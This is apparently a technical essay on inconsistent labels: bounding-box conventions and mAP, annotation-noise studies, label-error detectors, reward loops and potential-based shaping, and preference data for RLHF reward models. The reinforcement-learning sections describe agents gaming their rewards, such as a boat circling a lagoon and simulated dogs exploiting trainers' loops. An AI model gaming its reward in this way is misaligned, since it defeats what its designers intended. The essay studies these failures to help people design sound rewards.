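As with the essay grades, squared error leads to the mean, here 250 pixels, while absolute error makes every width from 200 to 300 equally good. A third option, which Chan, Gujarati and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Effect of Common Annotation Faults on Object Detection Techniques*, describe as common, is to train on IoU itself. A width w between the two conventions then has an average IoU of

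½(200/w + w/300),

which is 0.83 at either end and 0.82 in the middle. This loss slightly favours committing to one convention, and if the split is uneven, the more common convention wins.

The usual score for a detector is mean average precision (mAP). A program ranks the detector's boxes by confidence and accepts a box if its IoU with a labelled object of the same class reaches a threshold. Working down the ranking, it plots precision (the share of boxes so far that it accepted) against recall (the share of labelled objects found so far) and takes the area under the curve. mAP is this area averaged over the classes. The version used with COCO, a large Microsoft dataset of everyday photographs, also averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

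On a large test set with equal numbers of the two kinds of lizard box, the scores are roughly as follows:

| Predicted width | IoU with 200-pixel label | IoU with 300-pixel label | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| 250 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| 300 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

The 250-pixel box matches every label at the seven thresholds up to 0.80 and none at 0.85 or above, so its average is 0.70. The 200-pixel box matches every label at the four thresholds up to 0.65 and half of them at the other six, where precision stays near 0.5, recall stops at 0.5, and the area is about 0.25. Its average is 0.55.

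The detector with the best score is therefore the only one that follows neither convention. A team can spot this by looking at each threshold separately, since the 250-pixel detector's score falls to zero at 0.85. A team that uses only the 0.50 threshold will see a perfect score for all three detectors.

### New labels for COCO

Ma and colleagues tested the effect of a stricter convention on real photographs. They had 80,067 COCO images and 5,000 from Google's Open Images relabelled, with five classes from each collection. The 135 COCO annotators first had to pass a trial on ten difficult images. Seven inspectors oversaw them and generally checked 30% to 60% of the results. A shared question sheet let everyone see how the project had settled doubtful cases.

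The new labels contain many more boxes (569,309 for COCO, up from 394,620). The original labels missed some objects and sometimes used one box for a crowd where the new rules required a box for each person.

The researchers then trained detectors on the old and new labels and tested each on both. These are the mAP scores for Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector:

| Training labels | Test labels | COCO | Open Images |
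|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.352 | 0.387 |
| New | Original | 0.338 | 0.349 |
| Original | New | 0.309 | 0.426 |
| New | New | 0.327 | 0.465 |

The first and last rows use different test labels, so the apparent harm from relabelling on COCO and the apparent gain on Open Images come from comparing scores on two different tasks. With the test labels held fixed, Faster R-CNN always did better when the training labels followed the same convention. On Open Images, all five detectors did. The COCO results are less clear, because the other three detectors with usable results gained nothing from the new training labels, even on the new test labels.

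The class "person" shows how much the task can change. From the first row to the last, Faster R-CNN's score for people fell from 0.516 to 0.424 on COCO and rose from 0.176 to 0.459 on Open Images. Ma and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between their labeling rules for the two datasets. For COCO, annotators had to box as many people as possible, along with isolated body parts, reflections and people in posters. For Open Images, the rules recommended at most 15 boxes per class and excluded reflections, photos and body parts smaller than 20% of the whole body. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment changed all these rules at once, so it can't show how much each one mattered.

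Ma and colleagues also did not measure whether the new labels were more consistent, which they list as future work. The new COCO boxes may not be fully independent of the original ones. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst (2024), in *Label Convergence*, found that a suspiciously large number matched an original box exactly. They found no exact matches in three other collections with repeated labels, as one would expect of boxes drawn by hand. Some of the old COCO boxes may have been copied, although the documentation doesn't confirm this.

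### Errors added on purpose

In *Universal Noise Annotation*, Ryoo, Jo and colleagues (2023) deliberately corrupted the boxes in COCO's training labels to compare types of error, then trained Faster R-CNN on the result. The model scored 37.4 mAP (out of 100) with the original labels, and the table shows how many points it lost with the corrupted ones.

| Error in the training labels | 5% | 10% | 20% |
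|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Badly placed box | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Missing box | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Box around nothing | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| All four, each at this rate | 1.7 | 4.3 | 10.8 |

Ryoo and colleagues note that the combined loss at 20% is much larger than the sum of the four separate losses, and suggest that the errors reinforce each other. However, the last row contains about four times as many errors as the others. With each type at 5%, errors affect roughly 20% of the labels, and the loss of 1.7 points is close to the average of the four losses in the 20% column. At least at that level, mixing types of error therefore seems no worse than having the same number of errors of one type. The steep fall occurs when most of the labels are wrong.

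Schubert, Riedlinger and colleagues report a similar figure in *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection*. They altered 20% of the labels in a set of driving photographs, split equally among the same four types of error, and two detectors lost 1.8 and 3.9 points at an IoU threshold of 0.50. Missing boxes can do more harm than this, because training treats an unlabelled object as background. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst cite an experiment on another dataset in which removing 20% of the boxes lowered the score by about five points.

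Chan and colleagues tested the effect of bounding-box errors on road scenes, simulated driving and chest X-rays. They first introduced one error per image in up to 30% of the training images, and saw no significant change. This was a weaker test than the percentage of images suggests, because the road scenes average about seven boxes each. One error in 10% of those images affects only 1.4% of the boxes. They then corrupted 10% and 30% of all the boxes. Redundant boxes did the least harm, and every other type of error had a significant effect.

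Badly placed boxes were easy to miss in the mAP scores. When Chan and colleagues moved and shrank 10% of the boxes in the road scenes, one detector's mAP fell only from 0.44 to 0.43, while its score on their own measure fell from 0.59 to 0.51. Their measure excludes objects that the detector got wrong even with clean training labels. It also penalises some confusions more than others, so mistaking a truck for a traffic light lowers the score more than mistaking it for a bus. The misplaced boxes had apparently made the detector confuse very different kinds of object, particularly when the objects were small.

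The type of detector matters too. A two-stage detector, such as Faster R-CNN, first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies them, while a single-stage detector does both at once. Chan and colleagues found single-stage detectors more robust in crowded scenes, though they compared only three models. In experiments by Ryoo and colleagues, Faster R-CNN scored 37.4 before errors were added, and FCOS, a single-stage detector, scored 36.5. With all four errors at 20% each, Faster R-CNN fell to 26.6 and FCOS to 29.7. A variant of Faster R-CNN that concentrates training on the examples with the highest loss scored only 25.3, which makes sense because wrongly labelled examples tend to have a high loss.

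All these experiments introduced errors at random, so they are a reasonable guide to the effect of mistakes by tired annotators. We can learn little from them about what happens when half a team leaves tails out of its bounding boxes.

### Is agreement between annotators a ceiling?

Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst propose that contradictory test labels put a limit on any detector's score, which they call label convergence. To estimate it, they used 5,000 images from LVIS, a collection with 1,203 classes, that two people had labelled under the same guidelines. The method scores one person against the other:

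1. Treat one person's boxes as if a detector had predicted them, all with a confidence of 0.99, and the other person's as the correct answers. Switch the roles at random.
2. Match the boxes by IoU and calculate mAP over the usual ten thresholds.
3. Repeat this for 1,000 samples, each containing 10% of the images.

The average was 65.08 mAP, with a 95% interval from about 62.63 to 67.52. Co-DETR, one of the best detectors at the time, scored 66.8 on the same images. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst concluded that detectors were already good enough for current tasks and that the labels were limiting their performance.

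Some collections have more than two annotators per image, and mAP can't compare three people at once. For these, the researchers used Krippendorff's alpha, the measure applied earlier to the scratched pills. They first had to decide which boxes referred to the same object. For each pair of annotators, a program tries to match the boxes so that the total of 1 − IoU is as small as possible. If one annotator has no matching box, the program fills the gap with a dummy class, which counts as a disagreement. Alpha then compares the classes within each match. A straight line fitted to collections with two sets of labels converts the result to a score:

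mAP = 0.836α + 0.197.

This gave ceilings of 80 to 84 for a collection of historical page layouts and 44 to 50 for chest X-rays. The best detectors scored well below these, at 49.84 and 31.4. The formula is approximate, since perfect agreement would give an impossible mAP of 1.03. It also relies partly on Ma and colleagues' new labels, which the researchers considered too unreliable for estimating a ceiling directly.

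The LVIS figure is a useful measure of agreement, but a detector can exceed it in several ways. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst acknowledge that if most annotators follow the same convention, a detector can learn it and agree with the test labels more often than two randomly chosen annotators agree with each other. The same could happen if conventions differ between sources and the detector can recognise the source from the image.

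A detector can also score higher than the annotators do against each other, by averaging their conventions. Suppose two annotators each include the lizard's tail half the time, at random. Scored against each other, they get 0.55. A detector that always predicts 200 pixels also gets 0.55, but one that always predicts 250 gets 0.70.

Confidence scores give detectors another advantage over human annotators. Suppose 80% of one person's boxes match another person's labels, and those matches cover 80% of the labelled objects. The person's boxes all have the same confidence, so correct and incorrect boxes are mixed throughout the ranking, and the area under the precision-recall curve is about 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A detector that produces the same boxes but ranks all the correct ones first scores 0.80.

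The interval is also too wide for judging whether a detector has reached the limit, because it describes how much the score varies between samples of 500 images. If mAP behaved like a simple average, the interval for all 5,000 images would be about a third as wide, roughly 64.3 to 65.9, and Co-DETR's 66.8 would be above it.

A score near the level of human agreement is therefore a reason to examine the test labels, since any further gain may come from learning the annotators' habits. A team could check this by having some of the test images relabelled under a written convention and seeing whether the gain remains.

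### Scores with a margin for imprecise boxes

Even annotators who follow the same convention don't place edges identically. *Noise-Aware Evaluation of Object Detectors*, by Murrugarra-Llerena and Jung, cites earlier comparisons of annotators' boxes that found an average IoU of 0.87 or 0.88. It proposes reporting a detector's score with upper and lower bounds that allow for this variation.

The bounds follow from treating 1 − IoU as a distance between boxes. The direct distance from a detection to the true box can't be greater than the distance that goes by way of the annotator's box. If ε is the distance between the annotator's box and the true one, then

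IoU(detection, label) − ε ≤ IoU(detection, truth) ≤ IoU(detection, label) + ε.

Nobody knows ε for a particular box, so Murrugarra-Llerena and Jung estimated its average for each object size. They treated Ma and colleagues' new COCO boxes as correct and compared the original boxes with them. The average ε was about 0.2 for boxes less than 32 pixels on each side, and 0.03 or less for boxes at least 96 pixels on each side.

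Scores on small objects are therefore very uncertain. YOLOv10 X, a recent detector at the time, scored 55.6 on small objects at a threshold of 0.50, with bounds of 46.3 and 60.0. Its overall mAP was 54.4, with bounds of 44.3 and 63.0. At a threshold of 0.95, the lower bound for small objects was zero for every detector. The ranking of two detectors could also change. A smaller version of YOLOv10 beat a rival on small objects by 26.8 to 26.2, but its upper bound was lower, at 38.5 against 39.1.

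These bounds are wide partly because they assume that all labelling errors shift the score in the same direction, whereas real errors would partly cancel out. But the estimate of ε may be too low. Murrugarra-Llerena and Jung discarded the largest differences as outliers, which reduced 284,392 pairs of boxes to 165,840. This probably removed many differences in convention, such as whether to include a tail. Any new boxes copied from the old ones would also make annotators look more precise than they are. The method is best suited to judging whether a small lead on small objects is meaningful.

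### Searching for bad boxes

Two methods find suspect boxes by comparing the labels with a trained detector's predictions. Tkachenko, Thyagarajan and Mueller (2023), in *ObjectLab*, score each image. As in confident learning, the predictions come from a detector that hasn't trained on the image in question. The score combines checks for three kinds of error:

- **Overlooked object.** The detector is more than 95% confident about a box, and no labelled box of that class overlaps it.
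- **Badly placed box.** The labelled box differs from the closest overlapping prediction of the same class.
- **Wrong class.** A very similar predicted box belongs to another class, again with more than 95% confidence.

Within each check, the worst boxes count most towards the image's score, so one bad box isn't lost among twenty good ones. People then review the images with the lowest scores.

Schubert and colleagues' method, loss inspection, scores individual boxes instead. It uses a two-stage detector and calculates the same losses as in training for each box's class and position. It adds up the losses from both stages and sends people the boxes with the highest totals. It also feeds the labelled boxes into the second stage as proposals, so it checks a label even where the detector finds only background.

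| Method and data | What people reviewed | Share with a real error |
|---|---|---|
| ObjectLab, COCO, stronger detector | 100 images | 71% |
| ObjectLab, COCO, weaker detector | 100 images | 57% |
| Loss inspection, COCO | 200 boxes | 24.5% |
| Loss inspection, COCO, missing boxes only | 200 boxes | 61% |
| Loss inspection, Pascal VOC, missing boxes only | 200 boxes | 71.5% |
| Loss inspection, KITTI | 200 boxes | 47.5% |
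| Loss inspection, a company's photographs of car parts, missing boxes only | 200 boxes | 97% |

The two methods aren't directly comparable here, because an image with many boxes has more chances to contain an error. In both cases, the researchers also judged the errors themselves. Tkachenko and colleagues work for Cleanlab, which publishes the ObjectLab software. When they used a simpler approach, ranking the same COCO images by each image's own mAP, only 22% and 17% of the top 100 had an error. On a smaller set of COCO images with independently checked labels, 49 of ObjectLab's top 100 were mislabelled with the stronger detector and 43 with the weaker one. A random 100 would include about 12 mislabelled images.

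Schubert and colleagues had noticed that missing boxes were the most common error in COCO, but the first 200 suspects from their loss inspection included none. Labelled objects that the detector failed to recognise had filled the top of the list. Loss inspection worked much better once they looked only for missing boxes. So it helps to look through some images first and then search for the kind of error they contain.

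ObjectLab misses labelled boxes around nothing, because it assumes that a box is well placed if no prediction of the same class overlaps it. Tkachenko and colleagues didn't come across any such errors, but such boxes made up 75 of the 96 errors that loss inspection found in KITTI, a collection of driving scenes. Many marked objects that had been visible a moment earlier and were now hidden, for instance behind a bus. Those boxes would be correct under a convention of tracking hidden vehicles, so reviewers need to know the convention before they delete anything.

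Like confident learning, both methods work less well when the model has trained on bad labels. In Schubert and colleagues' tests on driving photographs with simulated errors, one version of loss inspection reached a best F1 score of 57% when the detector was trained on the original labels, but only 36% when 20% of the training labels were wrong.

A split between conventions is especially hard for these methods to find. If a detector has learned to draw lizard boxes 250 pixels wide, its predictions are about equally close to both kinds of label, so neither looks wrong. If it has learned the more common convention, it will flag the other one whether or not it is correct, as with the daytime cyclists. Plotting the ratio of box width to height for each annotator would show the split much more clearly.

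COCO still has some inconsistent labels. Tkachenko and colleagues estimate that about 5% of its images have an overlooked object, 3% a badly placed box and 0.7% a wrong class. Among the lowest-scoring images, they also found photographs of people that were labelled "person" in some images but not in others, sofas that were sometimes labelled as chairs, and SUVs that were labelled as cars in some places and trucks in others. Correcting only the flagged SUVs would leave the others inconsistent, so a team has to choose a rule and then check every box labelled "car" or "truck".

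## Giving similar situations the same reward

A badly drawn bounding box does limited damage because an object detector doesn't influence which photographs it trains on. If one label in a thousand is wrong, it accounts for about a thousandth of the training, however long training lasts. In reinforcement learning, the policy's actions determine which situations it encounters next. If one situation in a thousand gets too high a reward and the policy can return to it, training favours policies that keep returning, and that situation can end up supplying most of the experience.

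When a situation earns too little reward, the policy learns to avoid it and so gathers little further evidence about it. This does no harm if another route is just as good, but if the situation lies on the only route to the goal, the policy may never reach it.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* that most reinforcement learning methods allow for noisy rewards. As long as the reward is right on average, the noise averages out over repeated visits to the same situation. A reward that is wrong on average in particular situations is harder to handle. In one of their examples, an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to score by circling in a small lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race.

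### A loop that earns more than the goal

Hand-written rewards can fail like this without any bug or faulty sensor. Suppose an agent starts three steps from its goal. It earns 1 for each step closer, 0 for each step away and 5 more on arrival, with a discount of 0.95. Walking straight to the goal is worth

1 + 0.95 × 1 + 0.95² × 6 ≈ 7.4.

Stepping forward and back forever is worth

1 + 0.95² + 0.95⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 10.3.

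Every step closer earns the same reward of 1, so the rewards are consistent case by case. But a round trip also earns a positive total, even though it leaves the agent where it began, so an agent that maximises this reward will never arrive.

If each step away earns −1, the loop is worth 1 − 0.95 + 0.95² − …, or about 0.5, and walking to the goal is clearly better. Raising the arrival bonus from 5 to 10 also works at this discount, but at 0.99 the loop is worth about 50 and the walk about 13. With the original bonus and a discount of 0.9, the walk is worth 6.8 and the loop 5.3. A reward function that worked in one project can therefore fail in another that uses a different discount.

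Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) describe such a loop in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. They wanted an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. When they rewarded progress towards the goal, the agent learned to ride in a loop and keep collecting the reward.

### Extra rewards that cancel out

Adding rewards to guide a learner towards its goal is called shaping. It is tempting because a reward that comes only on arrival gives the learner nothing to go on until it first stumbles on the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds this reward to each move from s to s′:

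γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

On a path through the situations s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted sum of the extra rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The terms γΦ(s₁) and γ²Φ(s₂) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is left. The first term is zero if the task ends in a situation with zero potential, and it shrinks to zero if the path goes on forever and the potentials are bounded. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy gains this same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

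For the agent three steps from its goal, the potential could be minus its distance to the goal, which is −3 at the start and 0 at the goal. The three steps then earn extra rewards of 1.10, 1.05 and 1.00, which have a discounted sum of 3. Stepping back and forth forever or standing still forever also earns a discounted sum of exactly 3.

| Reward | Walk to the goal | Step forward and back forever | Stand still |
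|---|---|---|---|
| 5 on arrival only | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Plus 1 for each step closer | 7.4 | 10.3 | 0 |
| Plus 1 for each step closer, minus 1 for each step away | 7.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Plus the potential-based reward | 7.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Plus 1 for every step, whatever it is | 7.4 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

Only the potential-based reward keeps the walk's original lead of 4.5 over the alternatives. The plus-and-minus scheme in the third row leads to the right policy here, but it can lead to the wrong one elsewhere. Suppose a door beside the starting point ends the task with a reward of 4.6. Taking the door is slightly better than walking to the goal, which is worth 4.5. Under the plus-and-minus scheme, the walk is worth 7.4 and the door still 4.6, so the agent walks. Under the potential-based reward, the door is worth 7.6 and the walk 7.5, so the agent correctly takes the door. Ng and colleagues proved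 that, without further assumptions about the environment, any extra reward that isn't based on a potential may change which policy is best.

The last row of the table shows an easy mistake to make, which is adding the same positive amount to every reward. This is harmless if every path has the same number of steps, but if reaching the goal ends the task, it rewards the agent for staying away from the goal. Giving the goal a nonzero potential causes a similar problem, because γⁿΦ(sₙ) then depends on how long the agent took.

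*Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result by describing all the changes to a reward that leave the best policies the same. Many learners keep Q-values, which are running estimates of the total reward that will follow each action. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that a learner whose initial Q-values come from the potential makes the same updates throughout training as one that receives the shaping reward. A designer who can set the initial Q-values can therefore put the hints there and leave the reward unchanged.

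Potentials also help with rewards for intermediate achievements. If a robot earns 1 whenever it picks up a cup, it can collect that reward repeatedly by putting the cup down and picking it up again. If holding the cup has a potential of 1 instead, picking it up earns 0.95. Putting it down one step later earns −1, which is discounted to −0.95, so the two rewards cancel.

### People who reward a learner create loops too

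*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people avoid these loops when they give rewards themselves. The learner was a virtual dog on a grid of nine tiles, which had to follow a path up the left side and along the top into a house without walking on the four garden tiles. In the first experiment, 39 people recruited online each watched 24 single moves by 24 different dogs, which together covered every possible step. After each move, they set a slider between a mild electric shock (coded as −1) and a few treats (+1), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between.

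The researchers then added up the rewards and punishments a dog would receive for walking up the path, turning off through the garden and returning to the start. The total averaged +1.20 and was positive for 36 of the 39 participants. The participants had punished the two steps into and through the garden, but their rewards for the other four steps outweighed the punishments. 92% of them also said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all.

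Of the 39 participants, 17 rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones. Another 17 rewarded any step onto a path tile, even one leading away from the house. The second group's rewards were in a sense more uniform, because they treated every path tile as good, but they created a worse loop, since a dog could collect praise just by walking back and forth along the path. Only one participant gave rewards suited to a learner that maximises its total reward.

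In the second experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight simulated days. The dog followed a script in which it improved, did the task perfectly on days six and seven, and then walked the loop on day eight. People still gave the loop an average reward of +0.67, and 24 of the 37 gave it a positive total. Rewards for correct steps shrank as the dog improved but stayed above zero.

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) followed this up and found that when the dog had performed perfectly for seven days instead of two, the loop's average total was no longer clearly different from zero, so people do eventually cut back. In the more telling experiment, 180 people trained dogs that actually learned from the feedback, each running one of six algorithms. Two of the algorithms treated the feedback as information about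 which actions were correct, and people taught them the whole task. The other four maximised total reward. They learned to stay on the path, but people couldn't get them to go into the house reliably, because the dogs exploited the loops and their trainers kept rewarding them for it. A simulated trainer that rewarded only arrival and punished wrong turns taught the task to all six algorithms, so the task itself wasn't too hard for them.

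Someone giving live rewards to a reward-maximising learner can copy that simulated trainer. Rewarding the learner only when it finishes the task removes the loop, as does punishing backward steps enough to cancel the reward for forward steps.

### The same step earns praise, then a scolding

The rewards that people give also depend on how well the learner has been doing. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, had people train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing some green tiles. In the first two rounds, the dog either walked straight through the green tiles (bad), took a detour around them (alright) or took the shortest permitted route (good). In the third round every dog took the detour. The researchers compared the feedback for its first step, on a scale from −50 to 50:

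| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean feedback for the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step when it was an improvement and punish it otherwise. Earlier studies had found that trainers reward less as training goes on, but this might have been due to fatigue, which could explain smaller rewards but not punishments. The evidence doesn't support a steady decline, though, because the difference between the "alright" and "good" dogs was not statistically significant. Individual responses also varied widely.

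These responses are contradictory as rewards, because the dog gets a different number for making the same move from the same tile. The trainers used the dog's track record, which isn't part of the situation the learner sees. The spam labels from an annotator who could see each sender's history had a similar cause.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose changing how the learner interprets the number. They suggest that human feedback resembles what researchers call the advantage of an action a in situation s:

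A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where Q is the expected total reward from taking the action and then carrying on as usual, and V is the expected total from behaving as usual throughout. Suppose that three actions are worth 2, 5 and 8. For a learner that nearly always takes the worst one, the middle action has an advantage of about +3. Once the learner nearly always takes the best one, the middle action's advantage is about −3 and the best action's is about zero. Feedback of this kind is consistent if a "case" includes the learner's current behaviour.

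Their algorithm, COACH, therefore makes an action more likely when a person praises it and less likely when they punish it, in proportion to the feedback, instead of trying to maximise the feedback. It changes nothing when the person is silent. If the feedback follows the advantage, the algorithm converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. Real trainers depart from this, for instance by continuing to praise a dog that already does everything right, but this is probably harmless because it only strengthens a correct habit.

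The researchers compared COACH with TAMER, an earlier method that uses feedback to estimate a fixed score for each action in each situation. They trained a small wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, using many rewards in quick succession, and to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed still, but under TAMER, it drove forward after they gave it a single reward for staying. That reward was smaller than the total from the earlier rapid series, so TAMER lowered its score for staying still. In COACH, any reward for staying still makes the robot more likely to do it again.

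COACH learned five behaviours on the robot, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned the three simplest. The comparison is only suggestive, because the trainer was one of the researchers and used the strategies that COACH was built for. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) later extended COACH to Minecraft, where the agent learned from raw screen images.

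Live feedback also arrives late, typically by 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so a reward could easily have gone to an action that the trainer hadn't yet seen. MacGlashan and colleagues credited each reward to the action taken six steps earlier and spread some of it over the steps before that.

### What a learner can't work out for itself

Everitt and colleagues show that an agent, however clever, can't identify and ignore wrong rewards without some assumption about where the errors are. In their model, each situation has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function, which can vary by situation, turns it into the reward the agent observes. They imagine a house robot that gets the maximum reading in the shower because the water short-circuits its sensor.

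The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image. If a situation's true reward is 0.9 in one world, it is 0.1 in the other, and the corruption is reversed too, so the agent observes the same rewards in both. It can't tell whether the shower's reward is wrong, or whether the shower is the one place where the sensor is right and the reward for baking cakes is wrong. The agent must therefore behave the same way in both worlds. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at each step, so a gain in one is an equal loss in the other. Every policy's worst-case loss, measured against an agent that knows the true rewards, is therefore at least half that of the worst possible policy.

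Knowing that errors are rare may not be enough for an agent to avoid them. Suppose at most two of ten situations have false rewards, at least half of the ten are truly worth 0.5 or more, and the agent can go to any of them. An agent that chooses the situation with the highest observed reward may still pick one with a false reward and lose 0.9 per step forever. An agent that tries to infer the true rewards can do just as badly, because it cannot learn which rewards are false.

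The solution is to get information about a situation from outside it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes the shower's reward only while standing in the shower, so it never gets evidence that the reading is false. A person could instead assess a recording of the shower episode later. Everitt and colleagues call this decoupled feedback, and illustrate it with two situations whose rewards are either 0 or 1. The agent observes 0 in the first and 1 in the second, and knows that at most one situation gives false readings. If it can observe each situation's reward only from within that situation, the true pair could be (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1). If it can observe both rewards from each situation and sees (0, 1) both times, that pair must be correct, since any other pair would mean that both situations give false readings.

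In general, the agent can learn the true rewards if every situation meets one of these conditions:

- The agent can observe its reward from a place known to be safe, such as a laboratory where the designers have checked the sensors.
- The agent can observe its reward from more than 2q places, where q is the largest number of places that could be giving false readings.

If at most two sources are false, for example, five are enough, because at least three will be correct and will outvote the others. This works only if the number of false sources is actually limited. Five copies of the same program, or five people who have all misunderstood the task, can all be wrong at once. Everitt and colleagues consider their assumption natural for faulty sensors and less suited to a supervisor who consistently misjudges.

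They also suggest having the agent choose randomly among situations with high observed rewards. If 100 situations have high observed rewards and two of those rewards are false, a random choice is wrong 2% of the time, while always taking the highest could be wrong every time. This helps only when good situations greatly outnumber those with false rewards.

### Checking a reward before training on it

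A designer can test for inconsistency by taking a recorded episode, changing something that shouldn't matter, and computing the reward again. In a driving simulator, this could be the number of decisions per second. If the car receives 0.1 per decision for staying in its lane, going from 10 to 20 decisions per second doubles its reward per minute. The car still receives the same single penalty for a crash, so it now takes half as much driving time to make up for one. For rewards given by people, a designer can adapt MacGlashan and colleagues' experiment by showing a trainer the same step once after bad behaviour and once after good behaviour, and checking whether the reward changes.

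The designer has to search for loops separately, because every step in a loop can have a sensible reward. If one lap takes n steps and has a discounted return of G, repeating it forever is worth G/(1 − γⁿ), which the designer can compare with the value of finishing. A positive G isn't necessarily a fault. With the potential-based reward in the table, the first lap earns 0.29, but so does standing still for two steps.

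In a small environment, a program can find the worst loops by computing the policy with the highest return and following it. Ho and colleagues computed the best policy for each of their 39 participants' rewards, followed it from the start, and checked whether it returned to a tile it had already visited. At a discount of 0.99, 38 of the 39 policies did. In a larger environment, a designer can briefly train an agent that needs little compute and look for episodes that revisit the same places or never end. Cutting episodes short doesn't solve the problem, because a dog limited to eight steps can still take a short loop through the garden and reach the house in time.

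The reward function should also rank whole trajectories as people would. Suppose a car earns 1 for every 100 metres and loses 10 for a crash, and someone compares three trips:

| Trip | Reward | Rank by reward | Rank by a sensible person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives 5 km safely | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| Drives 4 km, then crashes | 30 | 2 | 3 |
| Stays parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |

People should do their ranking before they see the rewards. The mismatch here shows that the reward for one kilometre of progress cancels out the penalty for a crash, so a car that crashed every two kilometres would outscore a parked one. Someone reading the formula could easily miss this, because −10 looks like a large penalty beside 1. People can also use such comparisons to train a reward model in place of a hand-written formula.

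*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) sets out eight conceptually simple sanity checks for reward functions and applies them to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. The checks revealed several problems that recurred across the publications. Most of the publications had appeared at leading conferences and journals, so peer review evidently isn't a substitute for the checks. Many of the checks would work for any function that scores whole trajectories.

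Such checks are hard to do by hand in a complicated environment. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which also deals with driving, found no other comprehensive method for validating reward functions. It describes one of the eight checks, whether a reward unintentionally encourages bad behaviour, as impractical to do by hand for driving. It suggests starting from programs that automatically generate dangerous traffic scenarios. A designer could then score the trips in those scenarios and rank them as above. This would find more mistakes than checking a few hand-picked trips, although somebody still has to decide the right ranking.

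Finally, a project should log every change to the reward with the date, the reason and a version number, as it would for a labelling rule. Designers often adjust a reward until the agent behaves well, and the log shows how many attempts that took. After 20 attempts, the reward may suit only the agent and environment they tested it on, so they should check it again before anyone uses it elsewhere. The version number also matters during training, because many algorithms store past experience and learn from it repeatedly. If the reward changes during training, the stored episodes keep the old values, and the agent trains on two different rewards for the same situation until someone recomputes the old ones.

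## Collecting consistent preferences for a reward model

Nobody can write a formula that scores a chatbot's answers as simply as the one that scored a car's trips. Developers usually have people compare answers and learn the reward from their choices, in three stages:

1. Annotators read a prompt with two answers and choose the better answer.
2. A reward model learns to give chosen answers higher scores than rejected ones.
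3. Reinforcement learning trains a policy to write answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as.

This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its third stage uses only the scores, so contradictory choices affect the policy through whatever scores fit them best.

### What random flips do to the scores

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the chance that an annotator prefers A is

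P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores give 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 2.20 gives 0.90. Suppose annotators really prefer A 90% of the time, but 20% of the recorded choices are flipped at random. A then wins

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

of the recorded comparisons, and the fitted gap shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05. A still has the higher score, as we'd expect from the earlier result that random flips below one half leave the best answer unchanged.

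The flips shrink large gaps more than small ones. A true preference of 0.60 becomes 0.56, which reduces the gap from 0.41 to 0.24. A preference of 0.99 becomes 0.79, which reduces the gap from 4.60 to 1.35. So an answer that almost everyone prefers still has a larger lead than one that a smaller majority prefers, but the difference between the two leads is much smaller.

This matters because the third stage weighs the gaps against the penalty. Suppose the starting model writes A and B equally often, and the penalty is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved. The best policy writes A 90% of the time if the gap is 2.20, and 74% of the time if it is 1.05. A weaker penalty could bring this pair back to 90%, but it would be too weak for pairs with small gaps and too strong for pairs with large ones.

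### Preferences that no scores can represent

Suppose three annotators rank three answers. The first puts them in the order A, B, C, the second B, C, A and the third C, A, B. Each annotator is consistent, but two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. No set of scores can match all three majorities, because that would require r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). If the data contains equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit gives all three answers the same score, so the reward model predicts 50% for every pair.

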